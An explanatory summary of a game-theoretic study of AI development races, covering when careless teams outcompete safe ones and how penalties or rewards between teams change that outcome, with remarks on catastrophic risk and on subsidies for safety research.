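*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a race in which teams tend to copy the more successful strategy. In one example, careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but a careless winner may lose everything in a disaster.

If all the teams are careless, they progress 1.5 times as fast, which makes up for the danger as long as the chance of disaster is below one-third. Above one-third, they would all do better to be safe. But a careless team competing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so carelessness still spreads when the chance of disaster is anywhere below 78 per cent.

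Between those limits, Han and colleagues find that penalties usually help. A safe team can slow a careless one, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. This can reduce carelessness even if the safe team loses as much speed as its rival. Safe teams can also reward each other with help that speeds up their work. Rewards work better than penalties only if they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver.

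When the risk is below one-third, effective penalties backfire because they suppress fast development that would have left the teams better off. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high. Governments have used both penalties (carbon prices) and rewards (guaranteed prices for solar power) to address climate change. AI safety research may need subsidies too, because liability is a poor way to pay for public goods (Weil, 2024, *The limits of liability*).

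The warning about excessive penalties doesn't apply to catastrophic risk. In this model, a disaster wipes out the careless winner's gains and harms nobody outside the race, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as worth taking. If a disaster would also kill people outside the race, penalties that seem excessive to the teams could still be too weak to protect everyone else.
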